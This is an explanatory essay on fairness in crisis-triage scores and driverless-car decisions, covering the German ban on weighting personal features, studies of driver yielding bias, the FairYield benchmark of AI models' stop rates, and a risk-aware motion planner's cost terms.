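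Miller and colleagues then raised the cut-off for Black patients until the death rates among those eligible for treatment matched, which took 2 points. In a severe shortage with beds only for the top tier, this would move 2,601 Black admissions, or 15.6 per cent, into that tier. They count these admissions as inappropriately deprioritised. The method probably overstates the number, because it equalises the average risk of everyone in the tier, including many patients with very low scores. A Black patient with a score of 7 has been wrongly ranked only if their risk is as low as that of a white patient with a score of 5.

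Ashana, Anesi and colleagues (2021), in *Equitably Allocating Resources during Crises*, studied 113,158 patients with sepsis or acute respiratory failure at 27 hospitals, of whom 27,644 were Black. The score overestimated deaths among Black patients and underestimated them among white patients. In a simulation, this wrongly kept 9.4 per cent of all Black patients out of the highest priority group. Of the Black patients in the lower groups, 81.6 per cent should have been in the highest one, according to Penn LDI's *Racial Bias in Mortality Prediction Scores*, an account by one of the researchers. The abstract presents the 81.6 per cent figure in a way that reads as if most Black patients had low priority, but the two percentages together imply that only about 12 per cent were in the lower groups.

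Part of the problem is that the score measures kidney function using creatinine, a waste product in the blood. Black patients have higher average levels than white patients with equally healthy kidneys. When Ashana and colleagues left creatinine out, the miscalibration shrank. Much of the racial gap is therefore a fault in the score that better design could reduce, not a result of the impossibility theorems. In Miller and colleagues' data, 8.2 per cent of Black and 8.9 per cent of white admissions ended in death. Because these base rates are close, a calibrated score wouldn't need very different error rates for the two groups.

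### Age in triage

Death rates differ far more by age. Hermsen, Lyons and colleagues (2025), in *Age and Saving Lives in Crisis Standards of Care*, studied 7,660 patients on life support, nearly all with Covid, at 22 hospitals. For patients under 40 in the half of the data used for testing, the SOFA score predicted that 13 per cent would die, and 5 per cent did. For those over 80, it predicted 14 per cent, and 31 per cent died.

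Adding age to the score largely fixed its calibration. Each decade of age now counts as much as 2.6 SOFA points. An 80-year-old with a SOFA score of 3 gets a total of 19, while a 40-year-old with a SOFA score of 10 gets about 16 and goes first, despite much worse organ failure. The new score still ranked patients only moderately well, with an AUC of 0.62 in the test data, compared with 0.54 without age.

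This is the same error as leaving age out of the severity model for cars, which understates the danger to older people. Correcting the severity estimate gives the car more reason to slow down for an older pedestrian, but correcting the hospital's score moves older patients down the queue.

The impossibility theorems also apply in full. Suppose a calibrated score flags patients as likely to die with a PPV of 0.5 and an FNR of 0.5 in both age groups. With base rates of 5 and 31 per cent, the identity gives false positive rates of 2.6 per cent for patients under 40 and 22.5 per cent for those over 80. More than a fifth of the older patients who would have lived would lose their place, and unlike the child on the kerb, they would be harmed by the mistake. A defender of the score can reply that it saves more lives overall, which may justify the policy but doesn't remove those patients' complaint.

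Many states have avoided using age for legal reasons. Hermsen and colleagues trace this to 2020 guidance from the federal health department's civil rights office. The guidance, which no court has tested, warned against denying care based on stereotypes about age or disability. Hermsen and colleagues argue that the law permits wider use of age than of race or sex, and that leaving age out is unfair to younger patients.

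### After the 2021 studies

Later work on race mostly confirmed the concern. A Chicago simulation described in BMJ's *The Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA) and revised ventilator triage guidance* (2021) gave ventilators to 44 per cent of Black patients and 54 per cent of white patients. In Boston, where hospitals scored 498 patients in advance in case resources ran short, *Assessment of a Crisis Standards of Care Scoring System for Resource Prioritization* found that Black patients were nearly twice as likely as other patients to fall into the lowest priority group. These gaps show who would have gone without scarce resources, but they don't by themselves show miscalibration, since one group may have been sicker.

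According to the Network for Public Health Law's *Addressing Disparities in Crisis Standard of Care Implementation*, Massachusetts changed its plan to limit the points for high creatinine in patients with chronic kidney disease, and the civil rights office worked with several states to remove estimates of long-term survival from theirs. Adding age to the score, as Hermsen and colleagues proposed, narrowed the racial gap slightly. In their test data, 12.0 per cent of life-support episodes among Black patients ended in death, while the score predicted 13.6 per cent without age and 13.4 per cent with it.

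Researchers tested an updated score, SOFA-2, on more than 3 million admissions before publishing it in October 2025, but they didn't compare demographic groups. *Evaluation of SOFA-2 Score Performance Across Demographic Subgroups* (Ellen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) made that comparison for 64,015 patients at one Boston hospital. Calibration varied only modestly between patients of different recorded races, which is encouraging but not conclusive, because the data came from a single hospital. The age problem remained, with the odds of death for patients aged 75 and over about 1.5 times what the score predicted.

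When patients were grouped by race, the score was worst calibrated for the 14.3 per cent whose race the hospital hadn't recorded. Their death rate was 14.1 per cent, nearly double the overall rate, and their odds of death were about 1.9 times the predicted odds. An auditor who dropped patients with missing data, as researchers often do, would miss this error.

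## The German rule against weighing personal features

German law limits how a driverless car may use a pedestrian's age, although adding a patient's age can improve a hospital's triage score. The limit began as a recommendation from a commission that Germany's transport minister appointed in 2016. Its fourteen members included philosophers, lawyers, engineers, a bishop and managers from Daimler and VW, and the former constitutional judge Udo Di Fabio chaired it. The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) published 20 rules, the ninth of which covers unavoidable accidents.

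### The four parts of rule 9

Rule 9 begins by strictly prohibiting "any distinction based on personal features", which it lists as age, gender and physical or mental constitution. If a car is bound to hit either a child or an older person, the choice between them must not depend on their ages.

The rule then prohibits offsetting victims against one another, so a car may not kill one bystander to save several other people. Under the next sentence, however, general programming to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable". The commission explains this apparent contradiction by pointing out that when engineers write the software, nobody knows who will be in a particular accident. If the programming reduces the risk to every road user equally, it is in the interest of everyone, including those it later harms. The commission compares this to compulsory vaccination, which harms a few people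 whom nobody can identify beforehand but lowers the risk for all.

The words "in equal measure" make this a demanding condition. Suppose half the pedestrians in a city usually walk alone and half walk in groups, and unavoidable accidents kill ten people a year in each half. Programming that cuts both figures to eight meets the condition. Programming that always steers away from groups might cut deaths to four among people who walk in groups and raise them to twelve among people who walk alone. Both versions save four lives a year, but the second makes solitary walkers worse off. If older people walked alone more often, the second version would also shift risk onto them without using anyone's age.

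The commission refused to conclude that a car may sacrifice one person to save several. It thought a different answer might be right when several lives are already under imminent threat, such as when a car heading for three people can still swerve enough to hit only one of them. The members could not agree on such cases and recommended further study.

Under the last part of the rule, people who take part in creating the risks of traffic must not sacrifice those who don't, so a car may not mount the pavement and hit a walker to save its passenger. The commission was equally unwilling to make occupants give up their lives for others. In *Programmers should not decide who lives and who dies*, an interview with his university, TUM, the business ethicist and commission member Christoph Lütge describes a child appearing in front of a car on a narrow road beside a sheer drop. He argues that programmers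 can't decide to sacrifice the driver, so the car can only brake as effectively as possible. The rule leaves open whether the child counts as "non-involved".

### Human dignity and the hijacked plane

The commission drew its refusal to offset lives from the Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of 15 February 2006* (2006). The case concerned a law that let the armed forces shoot down a hijacked plane if the attackers were about to use it to kill people on the ground. The court held that the law violated the right to life and the guarantee of human dignity in Germany's constitution, because the state would be killing innocent passengers and crew as a means to save others.

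The court also rejected several defences of the law. It called the claim that people accept the risk of a shoot-down when they board "an entirely preposterous fiction". To the argument that the passengers were doomed anyway, it replied that a life has the same protection however short it is likely to be, and that officials on the ground could rarely be sure the passengers were beyond saving. The state has a duty to protect the people below, but only by means that the constitution allows. The court treated a plane carrying only the attackers differently, because they had set events in motion and could stop them at any time.

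In the same judgment, the court stated that everyone has dignity regardless of their characteristics or their physical or mental state. In *Tod durch Algorithmus* ("Death by algorithm"), the legal scholar von Ungern-Sternberg (2019) bases the ban on weighing personal features on this principle. She adds that a ban on distinctions by race, religion or sex needs no further justification in Germany, given the crimes of the Nazi regime. Her reasoning would therefore cover skin tone, although rule 9 doesn't list it. She also argues that the principle of dignity binds private companies as well as the state, so a carmaker could not avoid it by writing the software itself.

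Lütge argues that a car may be programmed to reduce casualties even if dignity rules out shooting down the plane. The plane contains real people whom we can identify, he says, while engineers write general software without knowing or classifying the victims. He adds that the number of victims is not all that matters, since a car should not fatally injure one person to avoid merely grazing several.

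His distinction is weaker than it appears, because the court struck down a statute, which is also a general rule that legislators write before anyone knows who will be on the plane. Von Ungern-Sternberg offers a better argument. A shoot-down order kills people directly, whereas software that counts potential victims distributes the risks of driving to protect as many lives as possible. The outcomes of a crash are also less certain. In her example, a pedestrian in the path of a swerving car has an 85 per cent chance of injury and a 55 per cent chance of death, while the people on the plane would almost certainly die. But a 55 per cent chance of death is still very high, and the two cases become more alike as that chance approaches 100 per cent.

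### From recommendation to law

In 2021 Germany put part of rule 9 into its Road Traffic Act. The official text, the Bundesministerium der Justiz's *Straßenverkehrsgesetz* (1909), takes its date from the original act. As it stood in November 2023, section 1e required every vehicle with an autonomous driving function to have an accident-avoidance system that

- aims to avoid and reduce damage;
- takes the importance of different legal interests into account when harm to one or another is unavoidable, with human life as the highest priority;
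- provides for "keine weitere Gewichtung anhand persönlicher Merkmale", meaning no further weighting on the basis of personal features, when danger to one human life or another is unavoidable.

The manufacturer must make a binding declaration that the vehicle meets these requirements before the Federal Motor Transport Authority issues an operating permit. The section covers vehicles that operate without a driver in approved areas. Section 1a, on cars whose driver must be ready to take over, contains no such ban.

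The EU adopted a similar rule a year later for the approval of fully automated vehicles. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), the driving system must not provide for "any weighting on the basis of personal characteristics of humans" when a risk to one human life or another is unavoidable.

| | Rule 9 (2017) | Section 1e (2021) | EU regulation (2022) |
|---|---|---|---|
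| When it applies | Unavoidable accidents | Unavoidable danger to one life or another | Unavoidable risk to one life or another |
| What it bans | Any distinction by personal features | Further weighting by personal features | Any weighting by personal characteristics |
| Features it names | Age, gender, physical or mental constitution | None | None |
| Numbers of victims | No offsetting, but general programming to reduce injuries may be justifiable | No specific rule | No specific rule |
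| People outside the car | No sacrifice of the uninvolved | No specific rule | No lower priority than people inside |

The two binding texts are narrower than rule 9 in two respects. They ban only weighting by personal features, whereas rule 9 bans any distinction based on them, such as labelling a pedestrian as a child. They also apply only when lives are at stake, whereas rule 9 covers any unavoidable accident, including one that could cause nothing worse than broken bones. Section 1e is broader than it might have been in another respect. Its third requirement refers to danger (*Gefährdung*), while the second refers to actual harm (*Schädigung*), so the ban applies before anyone is hurt.

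Neither text adopted the ban on offsetting victims. A 2022 German decree did add a version of the rule on outsiders, under which a car must not prioritize protecting its occupants over protecting people outside it.

The EU amended its regulation in March 2026. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) leaves the ban on weighting unchanged and adds technical requirements for automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself. The amendment is meant to allow such cars in unlimited numbers. The EU had previously capped driverless vehicles at 1,500 registrations a year for each type.

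### A limit on inputs

Equalized odds, calibration and demographic parity all compare what happens to groups. The German rule instead restricts what may influence a decision. Let *x* stand for everything the car may take into account, such as positions and speeds, let *f* and *f′* be two possible sets of personal features, and let *D* be the manoeuvre it chooses. On a strict reading, the rule requires that in an unavoidable accident

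D(x, f) = D(x, f′).

Under the rule, the car must make the same choice whether the person in a given position is 30 or 75. An inspector could test this in a simulator without injury statistics, which is a considerable advantage because injuries involving robotaxis are rare.

The requirement doesn't make injuries equal. Suppose a car must hit either a 30-year-old or a 75-year-old at 52 km/h and chooses at random. By Monfort and Mueller's American estimates, a collision at that speed kills about 7 per cent of 30-year-olds and 24 per cent of 75-year-olds. Each person has a 50 per cent chance of being hit, so the risk of death is 3.5 per cent for the younger person and 12 per cent for the older. To equalise these risks, the car would have to hit the younger person 77 per cent of the time, which would bring both to about 5.4 per cent. This would satisfy demographic parity but break the German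 rule.

The rule also does not cover most driving decisions. A car's speed, its distance from the kerb and when it brakes affect injury risk on every trip, while unavoidable choices between lives are rare. The commission's fifth rule matters more for ordinary driving. Under that rule, cars should drive defensively, anticipate danger and pose as little risk as possible to vulnerable road users.

### Schools and the duty of special care

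A car that slows down outside a school does not break the rule, even if its maker chose the lower speed because of children's ages. The car is not yet facing an unavoidable accident, and its software can rely on the place and the time of day without classifying anyone. German policy already takes this approach. The Bundesrat's *Erste Verordnung zur Änderung der Straßenverkehrs-Ordnung* (2016), a draft amendment to the traffic code, proposed making it easier to impose 30 km/h limits on stretches of main road in towns, partly to protect weaker road users, especially children and older people. A car that takes half a second to react and then brakes at 0.8 g needs about 19 metres to stop from 50 km/h, but less than 9 metres from 30 km/h.

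The traffic code even requires drivers to pay attention to who is near them. Section 3(2a), as published by the Bundesministerium der Justiz, requires anyone driving to rule out endangering children, older people and people who need help, in particular by slowing down and being ready to brake. Section 1e, which bans weighting by personal features, also makes autonomous vehicles obey the traffic rules that apply to drivers, so they must take special care around children and older people. The EU regulation has the same effect because it requires vehicles to follow the traffic rules of the country they are in.

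Section 3(2a) requires drivers to prevent danger, while the ban on weighting begins when danger to somebody's life has become unavoidable. Suppose a car passes between a child on the left kerb and a 40-year-old on the right. It can slow down and move half a metre to the right to leave the child more room. If its brakes then fail and it can only choose which of them to hit, it must no longer consider the child's age.

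This works only if "danger" means a concrete threat to someone's life. Moving to the right makes a collision with the adult very slightly more likely, and if every tiny risk counted as danger, the ban would apply to nearly every movement of the steering wheel and would clash with the duty of care. Even with this narrower meaning, engineers face a practical problem, because a planner that gives extra weight to children's safety in all its calculations would have to drop that weight once an accident became unavoidable. It would be simpler to express the duty of care as a speed limit near children and leave age out of the comparison between possible collisions.

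### Body mass, height and helmets

A severity model may need a person's mass and height, and both could count as "physical constitution". A pedestrian's mass barely affects how much a collision changes their speed, so a designer could enter the same mass for everyone with almost no loss of accuracy. Height probably matters more, because it affects whether the front of the car strikes a person's legs or chest.

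Von Ungern-Sternberg argues that a car may use personal features to predict how badly a collision would hurt someone, but not to determine how much a life is worth. Avoiding deaths is the law's highest priority here, and the car needs accurate predictions to do that. She accepts that the car would often put the risk on men and younger people, since they are more likely to survive.

It is doubtful whether section 1e permits this. She was writing about what the constitution requires, two years before the section became law. The word "further" could support her if it means that the car may first predict the harm to each person but must then add no weighting. But it could equally refer to the preceding requirement, which ranks life above property. The section would then rule out any role for personal features once lives are at stake. The EU regulation does not contain the word "further", and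 its ban on "any weighting" fits this strict reading better. It also says that the system should take account of the vulnerability of road users. A car can comply with both provisions by distinguishing between a pedestrian and a lorry driver, since being on foot is not a personal feature.

A cyclist's helmet is not a personal feature in the ordinary sense, because the cyclist can take it off. Von Ungern-Sternberg mentions riding without one, along with crossing at a red light, as conduct for which a cyclist might bear responsibility. If the car chooses by responsibility, it should hit the cyclist without a helmet, but if it chooses by predicted severity, it should hit the one with a helmet, as in Liu's example of the two motorcyclists. The wording of the rule does not exclude either policy. It would be wiser for the car to ignore helmets, because the first policy could punish cyclists with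 death for a minor risk they take mainly with their own safety, and the second would punish them for being careful.

### A detector that classifies nobody

The hardest case for the rule is a system that puts one group in more danger without choosing between people. In Li and Chen's tests, the YOLOX detector missed 42 per cent of children and about 12 per cent of adults, although it had no category for children and gave nobody's life a lower weight. A car that relied on it would comply with rule 9, section 1e and the EU's ban on weighting while exposing children to more danger. The car could even hit a child without detecting that there was an accident to avoid.

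Other provisions offer some protection. Section 3(2a) requires a car to rule out endangering children, which is hard to do if it can't reliably detect them. The EU regulation also requires vehicles to detect and respond to pedestrians and wheelchair users, and to drive with foresight where vulnerable road users may be hidden. None of these provisions requires a comparison of miss rates, so an inspector could approve a car without learning that it misses one group more often than another.

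The 2026 amendment comes closer to addressing the problem. Makers of valet-parking systems must now specify the "smallest relevant object", meaning the smallest vulnerable road user that the system can detect and react to. Tests then place such an object in the car's path, including behind curves and on ramps, and the car must stop. This sets a minimum standard for small people without recording anyone's age. But the manufacturer chooses the size. If it specified a person 1.1 metres tall, these tests would not show whether the car stops for a toddler, although the regulation separately requires the system to avoid all collisions with road users in its path. The size requirement also covers only parking systems, whose top speed is 30 km/h.

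### Objections to the rule

The Moral Machine, an online experiment whose results appeared in 2018, asked more than two million people which of two possible victims a driverless car should spare. Most preferred to save children over older people. A law that conflicts with such a common intuition could make people less willing to accept driverless cars.

Von Ungern-Sternberg replies that a majority can't decide whose life counts for less. An 18-year-old will live with the results of an election for much longer than an 88-year-old, yet each has one vote. German courts also do not punish killers more severely when the victim is younger. The law may use age to decide when people can vote or what they pay for life insurance, because neither use implies that some lives are worth less.

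A defender of the majority could use the commission's argument about vaccination to say that a rule favouring children might benefit everyone over a lifetime, since everybody was once a child. But people who are already old when the rule takes effect would bear the extra risk without ever having had the extra protection. The programming would therefore fail the commission's condition that it reduce the risk to each person in equal measure.

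Another objection is that the statute doesn't specify whether a car should hit one person to save five, which is the question people most want answered. Parliament left out the ban on offsetting without replacing it, so manufacturers can decide. Critics argue that this neglects the state's duty to protect life under the European Convention on Human Rights. They also argue that the 2006 judgment doesn't settle the matter, because a car choosing between uncertain collisions is too different from a fighter jet.

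The commission would answer that real dilemmas depend too much on the situation to standardise. That is a reason for modest rules, but without a rule the carmaker decides what the car does. The duty to avoid and reduce damage gives some guidance and could favour hitting fewer people. It doesn't settle harder comparisons, such as von Ungern-Sternberg's example of a 50 per cent risk of brain damage to one person against a 10 per cent risk of death to another. She also wants legislators to set the criteria, and considers counting victims lawful because it treats every life as equal. The criticism is therefore convincing, but it supports adding to the statute, and the ban on weighing personal features could stay as it is.

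The most difficult objection is that ignoring vulnerability is itself unequal treatment. Von Ungern-Sternberg quotes estimates that, when two drivers collide, a woman is 28 per cent more likely to die than a man of similar age, and a 70-year-old three times as likely as a 20-year-old. Software that treats everyone as equally robust underestimates the danger to more fragile people. In the example of the two pedestrians, a car that ignores vulnerability and chooses at random will kill about 15 or 16 people in every 100 such accidents, while one that always hits the younger person will kill only 7.

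Saving those lives would mean making younger people the target across an entire fleet, based on a guess about age from a camera image. Von Ungern-Sternberg herself is unsure how large a difference in risk should count, and suggests that the law define a range within which the car treats two risks as equal. Vulnerability is much easier to take into account before an accident becomes unavoidable. If the car had slowed down on seeing the 75-year-old, so that any impact came at 41 km/h instead of 52, that person's risk of death on impact would have been about 7 per cent, the same as the 30-year-old's at 52 km/h.

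## Driving decisions that depend on who the pedestrian appears to be

The German ban targets weightings that a car's makers build in. But even without being told to, human drivers treat pedestrians differently based on who they appear to be, and AI models that learn from human text and pictures may do the same. Unlike the gaps in detection, these differences arise after the driver or the car has seen the person.

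### Human drivers at crossings

For *Racial Bias in Driver Yielding Behavior at Crosswalks* (2014), Goddard, Kahn and Adkins sent six men, three Black and three white, over a marked crossing without traffic lights in Portland, Oregon. The men were in their twenties, had similar builds and wore identical clothes. Each stepped up to the kerb as cars approached and waited there until a driver gave way. Over 88 crossings, the Black men waited an average of 9.79 seconds, 32 per cent longer than the white men's average of 7.40. About two cars passed a Black man before one stopped, compared with one for a white man.

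The first driver to arrive stopped in 49 per cent of the Black men's crossings and 56 per cent of the white men's, a gap that could easily be chance. The difference was clearer among the drivers behind. Black men had to wait for two or more cars to pass in 45 per cent of crossings and white men in 22 per cent, perhaps because some drivers copied the car in front. Oregon law obliges drivers to stop only once a pedestrian has stepped into the road, so the experiment measured courtesy. Because there were only three men of each race, something about one of them, such as how firmly he looked at drivers, could also explain part of the gap.

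A larger follow-up by the same team did not reproduce the longer wait for Black pedestrians. In *Racial Bias in Drivers' Yielding Behavior at Crosswalks*, Kahn, McMahon and colleagues (2017) studied another Portland junction before and after the city painted a crossing and put up signs. A driver stopped in 19 per cent of 319 trials before the change and 97 per cent of 409 trials afterwards. After the change, Black and white pedestrians waited about equally long. The average wait fell from about 28 seconds to about 8, a far larger difference than any gap between groups.

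Some differences remained at the painted crossing, where the first car stopped for 59 per cent of white pedestrians and 49 per cent of Black pedestrians. Of the drivers who stopped for Black men, 71 per cent overshot the stop line, compared with 48 per cent of those who stopped for white men. Only one Black woman took part in this phase, so the results show little about Black women.

Results from other cities vary. In an experiment reported in *Examining racial bias as a potential factor in pedestrian crashes* (2017), one white woman and one Black woman crossed roads in Las Vegas. Denning writes in *The Role of Race—and Brain Science—in Pedestrian Fatalities* that race made no significant difference at the crossing in a low-income area, but that more cars drove through the one in a high-income area while the Black woman was already in the road. Because only one woman of each race took part,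 the experiment can't separate the effect of race from that of other differences between them. Streetsblog's *Most Milwaukee Drivers Don't Yield to Pedestrians at Crosswalks* (2018) describes a study in which drivers were 2 per cent more likely to yield to white pedestrians than to Black ones, and 6 per cent more likely to yield where the speed limit was 25 mph instead of 30.

The largest of these studies, *Disparities in Pedestrian Crossing and Driver Yielding Behaviors* by Haddad, Podnar and colleagues, analysed video of 2,767 encounters between real pedestrians and vehicles at two junctions in Austin, Texas. Drivers failed to give way to 12.5 per cent of white pedestrians and 16.9 per cent of Black pedestrians. After adjustment for age, time of day and other factors, drivers were 22 per cent more likely to fail to give way to Black and brown pedestrians than to white ones. This estimate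 is uncertain because only about 32 failures involved Black pedestrians and the researchers judged skin tone from distant video. The gaps by apparent age and homelessness were much larger. Drivers failed to give way to 23.2 per cent of people who looked over 40 and 39.7 per cent of people with visible signs of homelessness.

None of these studies counted injuries. A longer wait raises the risk of injury if a pedestrian loses patience and steps out in front of a car that isn't slowing. Suppose this happens once for every 1,000 cars that pass a waiting pedestrian. A pedestrian who is passed by two cars each time they cross would then have two dangerous encounters per 1,000 crossings, compared with one for a pedestrian who is passed by one car. In Austin, drivers failed to give way to 35 per cent of people who crossed against the signal or away from a crossing, compared with 12 per cent of those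 who crossed legally. Black pedestrians were also more likely to cross illegally, though the video can't show whether earlier waits were the reason.

### Changing one description in a written scene

Some developers want general-purpose AI models to make driving decisions because these models can interpret unusual scenes that no engineer has written a rule for. *LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding* (Yoldas, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces FairYield, a benchmark that tests whether these models stop more readily for some people than for others.

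Its "All Else Being Equal" test is for language models, so the researchers turned street images into text. They chose images in which a lone pedestrian near the car was about to cross, and used an image model to describe each one in up to five sentences. They deleted mentions of gender and discarded scenes whose text implied that the car had to stop, which left 3,157. Each language model then judged every scene several times, once as written and again with an added term for the pedestrian, such as "female", "Muslim" or "paralysed". Nothing else changed, so any change in the answer came from the added term.

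| Language model | Median stop rate | Notable results |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 | About 70% | 10% for "paralysed"; 61% for "female"; 92% with no gender given |
| Llama-3.1 | Almost 100% | 95% for "paralysed" |
| Mistral | Almost 100% | Lower for several disability and age descriptions |
| GPT-4o | Almost 100% | Differences of about 0.5 points between religions |

Qwen-3 would have driven on in about 2,840 of the 3,157 scenes when the pedestrian was described as "paralysed". GPT-4o's difference of half a percentage point amounts to only about 16 scenes. Yoldas and colleagues report that GPT-4o stopped significantly less often for Muslim, Christian and Sikh pedestrians than for Jewish ones. But they compared many pairs of descriptions, and at the usual 5 per cent level about one comparison in twenty would look significant by chance.

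Qwen-3's largest gaps don't fit the suggestion in their paper's title that the models copy human drivers. In most of the studies that Haddad and colleagues review, drivers were more likely to yield to women than to men, whereas Qwen-3 stopped less often for women. Qwen-3 also stopped less often for disabled people, and copying human drivers probably doesn't explain that. An older experiment cited by Goddard and colleagues found that drivers yielded more to people carrying a cane, and a later English study found no significant difference for people with wheelchairs or walking sticks.

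### What "paralysed" shows and religion does not

A model may have a low stop rate for "paralysed" pedestrians because it interprets the word to mean that they can't step into the road, so a low rate doesn't prove that the model values disabled people less. That interpretation would still be a dangerous mistake, because the scenes describe people who are trying to cross.

Llama-3.1's results fit this explanation. It stopped at least 99.6 per cent of the time for every other disability description, including "wheelchair user", and a paralysed person crossing a street is probably using a wheelchair. The model therefore seems to have misinterpreted one word. The explanation fits Qwen-3's results less well, because some of its lowest stop rates were also for people described as "nonspeaking" or as having ADHD, and neither condition prevents a person from crossing a street.

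Religion does not affect how a person moves or how badly a collision would hurt them. If a difference by religion is real, however small, the model is responding to religion itself. GPT-4o's half-point difference would then be clearer evidence of weighing a personal feature than Llama-3.1's five-point difference, although the larger difference would endanger more people.

A difference in how a car treats pedestrians is not always a fault. A car that stopped more readily for a child or a blind person would fail a strict all-else-equal test while doing what the German traffic code requires of drivers. Researchers could separate the effect of physical facts from that of labels by stating in every version of the test that the person is crossing in a wheelchair at walking pace, and varying only the word for the person's condition.

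### Comparing an image model with itself

Photographs that differ only in the pedestrian are hard to find, so FairYield's "Self-Consistency" test for image models relies on the model's own answers. The researchers first ask the model whether the pedestrian intends to cross, whether the car must stop for them to cross safely, and whether stopping would be enough. They keep only the images for which the model answers yes to all three. They then ask, in separate questions, whether the car should stop and what the pedestrian's gender, skin tone or religion is. If how often the model says to stop varies with its guess about the pedestrian, its decisions may depend on who it takes them to be.

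| Image model | Median stop rate | Notable results, by the model's own guess |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-VL | 30% | Women 35%, men 28% |
| SPHINX | 15% | Black 20%, white 10% |
| Qwen-2.5-VL | 8% | Lightest skin 7%, darkest skin 0% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 1% | Indian 50%, most other ethnicities below 4% |

The low stop rates are more alarming than the gaps. Each model usually answered that the car should not stop, just after agreeing that it needed to. Raising Qwen-2.5-VL's stop rate for dark-skinned people to 7 per cent would close the gap, but the model would still be unfit to drive a car.

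The gaps are also weaker evidence than those from the text test. A dim image might make a model both more likely to guess that someone has dark skin and less likely to answer that the car should stop. The two answers would then be correlated even if skin tone had no effect on the decision. Yoldas and colleagues acknowledge that scene context may influence this test. They also had to leave out GPT-4o, because its safeguard against profiling made it refuse to guess people's personal features.

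Edited photographs could provide a better test. *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos* (2026) used 480 images in which only facial features related to race and gender had changed. Five image models still gave different answers on matters such as a suitable salary. In street scenes, a face may be only a few pixels wide, so researchers would have to edit more than the face.

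### Newer models and models built for driving

FairYield's percentages don't predict how a robotaxi would behave. Apart from GPT-4o, the models are small, with about 7 to 13 billion parameters. The researchers chose small models partly because large ones are difficult to run inside a car. None of the models tested had special training for driving, and GPT-4o and Llama-3.1 date from 2024. Each model answered yes or no about a single scene and saw no later images that might have led it to correct a bad decision.

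There is some evidence that newer models respond less to appearance. *StylisticBias* (2026) measured how much a person's looks changed image models' social judgements. The effects of age, body type, ethnicity and gender were 22 to 32 per cent smaller in Gemma-4 than in Gemma-3. But a model's stated judgements are a poor guide to its decisions. *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (2026) cites earlier work in which AI agents acted in biased ways while expressing little bias in words.

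The closest evidence on models trained on driving data concerns perception. *AutoTrust* (Hua, Gao and colleagues, 2024) tested four such models and two general-purpose ones with questions about street scenes, such as what a cyclist was doing. The general-purpose models were about 5 to 10 per cent more accurate for younger pedestrians than for older ones, while the driving models did better on older people. Differences by race followed no common pattern. One driving model, DriveLM-Challenge, performed fairly evenly across racial groups, but it answered only 35 per cent of the benchmark's multiple-choice and yes-or-no factual questions correctly.

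*Controllable and Photorealistic Pedestrian Risky Motion Generation for End-to-End Driving Safety Evaluation* (2026) placed realistic computer-generated pedestrians in reconstructed street scenes and ran seven driving models through them. When the pedestrians moved dangerously, the models' average driving score fell from 88.8 to 47.4, mainly because of collisions and unfinished routes. Researchers could use the same method to compare how the models brake for pedestrians who move identically but differ in age, sex or skin tone.

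### A weighting that nobody programmed

Readers can confirm from the published code of Geisslinger and colleagues' planner that its severity model leaves out age and gender. Reading Llama-3.1's code would not show which personal characteristics affect its decisions, because the code only sets out how to combine billions of learned numbers. No line of it tells a car to ignore paralysed people, yet adding the word "paralysed" made the model drive on in about 160 of the 3,157 scenes.

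Engineers may not know which personal features reach the decision. The image model that wrote FairYield's scene descriptions mentioned the pedestrian's gender 258 times, although nobody had asked for it. In a car where one model describes the street and another uses that description to decide what to do, the second model would receive those words as input.

An inspector therefore has to test compliance with a ban on weighing personal features by running the finished system on scenes that differ only in the person. Reading the code can't establish compliance, and neither can a manufacturer's assurance that it programmed no such weighting. For the German ban, the scenes would also have to involve unavoidable danger to life, whereas FairYield covers ordinary stopping.

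Even if a model gave the same answer in all 3,157 scenes however the pedestrian was described, its answer could still change in up to about 0.1 per cent of similar scenes, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. For a fleet that meets a million pedestrians, that would be up to roughly 950 decisions. The result would also apply only to the version tested, so the inspector would have to repeat the test whenever the company retrained the model.

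## Dividing risk between people in motion planning

Unlike a language model, a motion planner can divide risk between people using a formula that engineers can read, test and change. Geisslinger and colleagues described such a planner in a 2022 preprint and published it in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in February 2023.

### Sorting the candidate paths

For each candidate path, the planner works out a separate risk for every road user it has detected and for its own car. The collision probability *p* and the harm *H* both change as the car moves along the path, so the planner takes the highest value that their product reaches:

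R = max (p × H), over all moments on the path.

Adding up the risk at each moment would count the same danger many times, because a pedestrian who is in the way after one second is probably still in the way a tenth of a second later. Using only the maximum can understate the risk when the car stays close to somebody for a long time.

The severity model that supplies *H* has one curve for people inside vehicles and another for people outside them. Its inputs are mass, speed, the collision angle and the part of the vehicle that is hit. In the American crash records the model is based on, impacts on the driver's side looked worse than impacts on the passenger's side because the driver's seat is occupied more often. Geisslinger and colleagues made the two sides symmetrical so that the model would not understate the danger to front-seat passengers.

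The planner then sorts the paths into four levels: those the car physically can't follow, those that lead to a collision, those that exceed the maximum acceptable risk, and valid ones. It chooses a path from the best level that isn't empty. If no path is valid, it ignores travel time and comfort and minimises the risk cost alone.

In his doctoral thesis, *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles*, Geisslinger (2024) simulated a car coming up behind a slow scooter on a country road with heavy oncoming traffic. The car overtook when there was no cap on risk but stayed behind the scooter when risk was capped at one in ten million, even though the planner had no rule about overtaking. The planner planned two seconds ahead. With a horizon of only one second, it could not properly assess the danger of overtaking.

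### The four terms of the risk cost

The risk cost of a path is where the planner divides risk between people. Geisslinger and colleagues define it as

J(Risk) = w(B) J(B) + w(E) J(E) + w(M) J(M) − w(B) J(R),

where each *w* is a weight and the terms, for *n* road users, are

- total risk, J(B) = (R₁ + … + Rₙ) / n;
- equality, J(E) = the average of |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| over all pairs of road users;
- the worst-off, J(M) = (the greatest harm H to anyone)^γ, with γ at least 1;
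- responsibility, J(R) = r₁R₁ + … + rₙRₙ, with each *r* from 0 up to, but not including, 1.

The third term uses harm instead of risk, so it ignores how likely a collision is. The other terms include collision probabilities, which are usually tiny, so the third term would far outweigh them if its exponent γ didn't shrink it. The exponent does this because a number between 0 and 1 gets smaller when raised to a power above 1.

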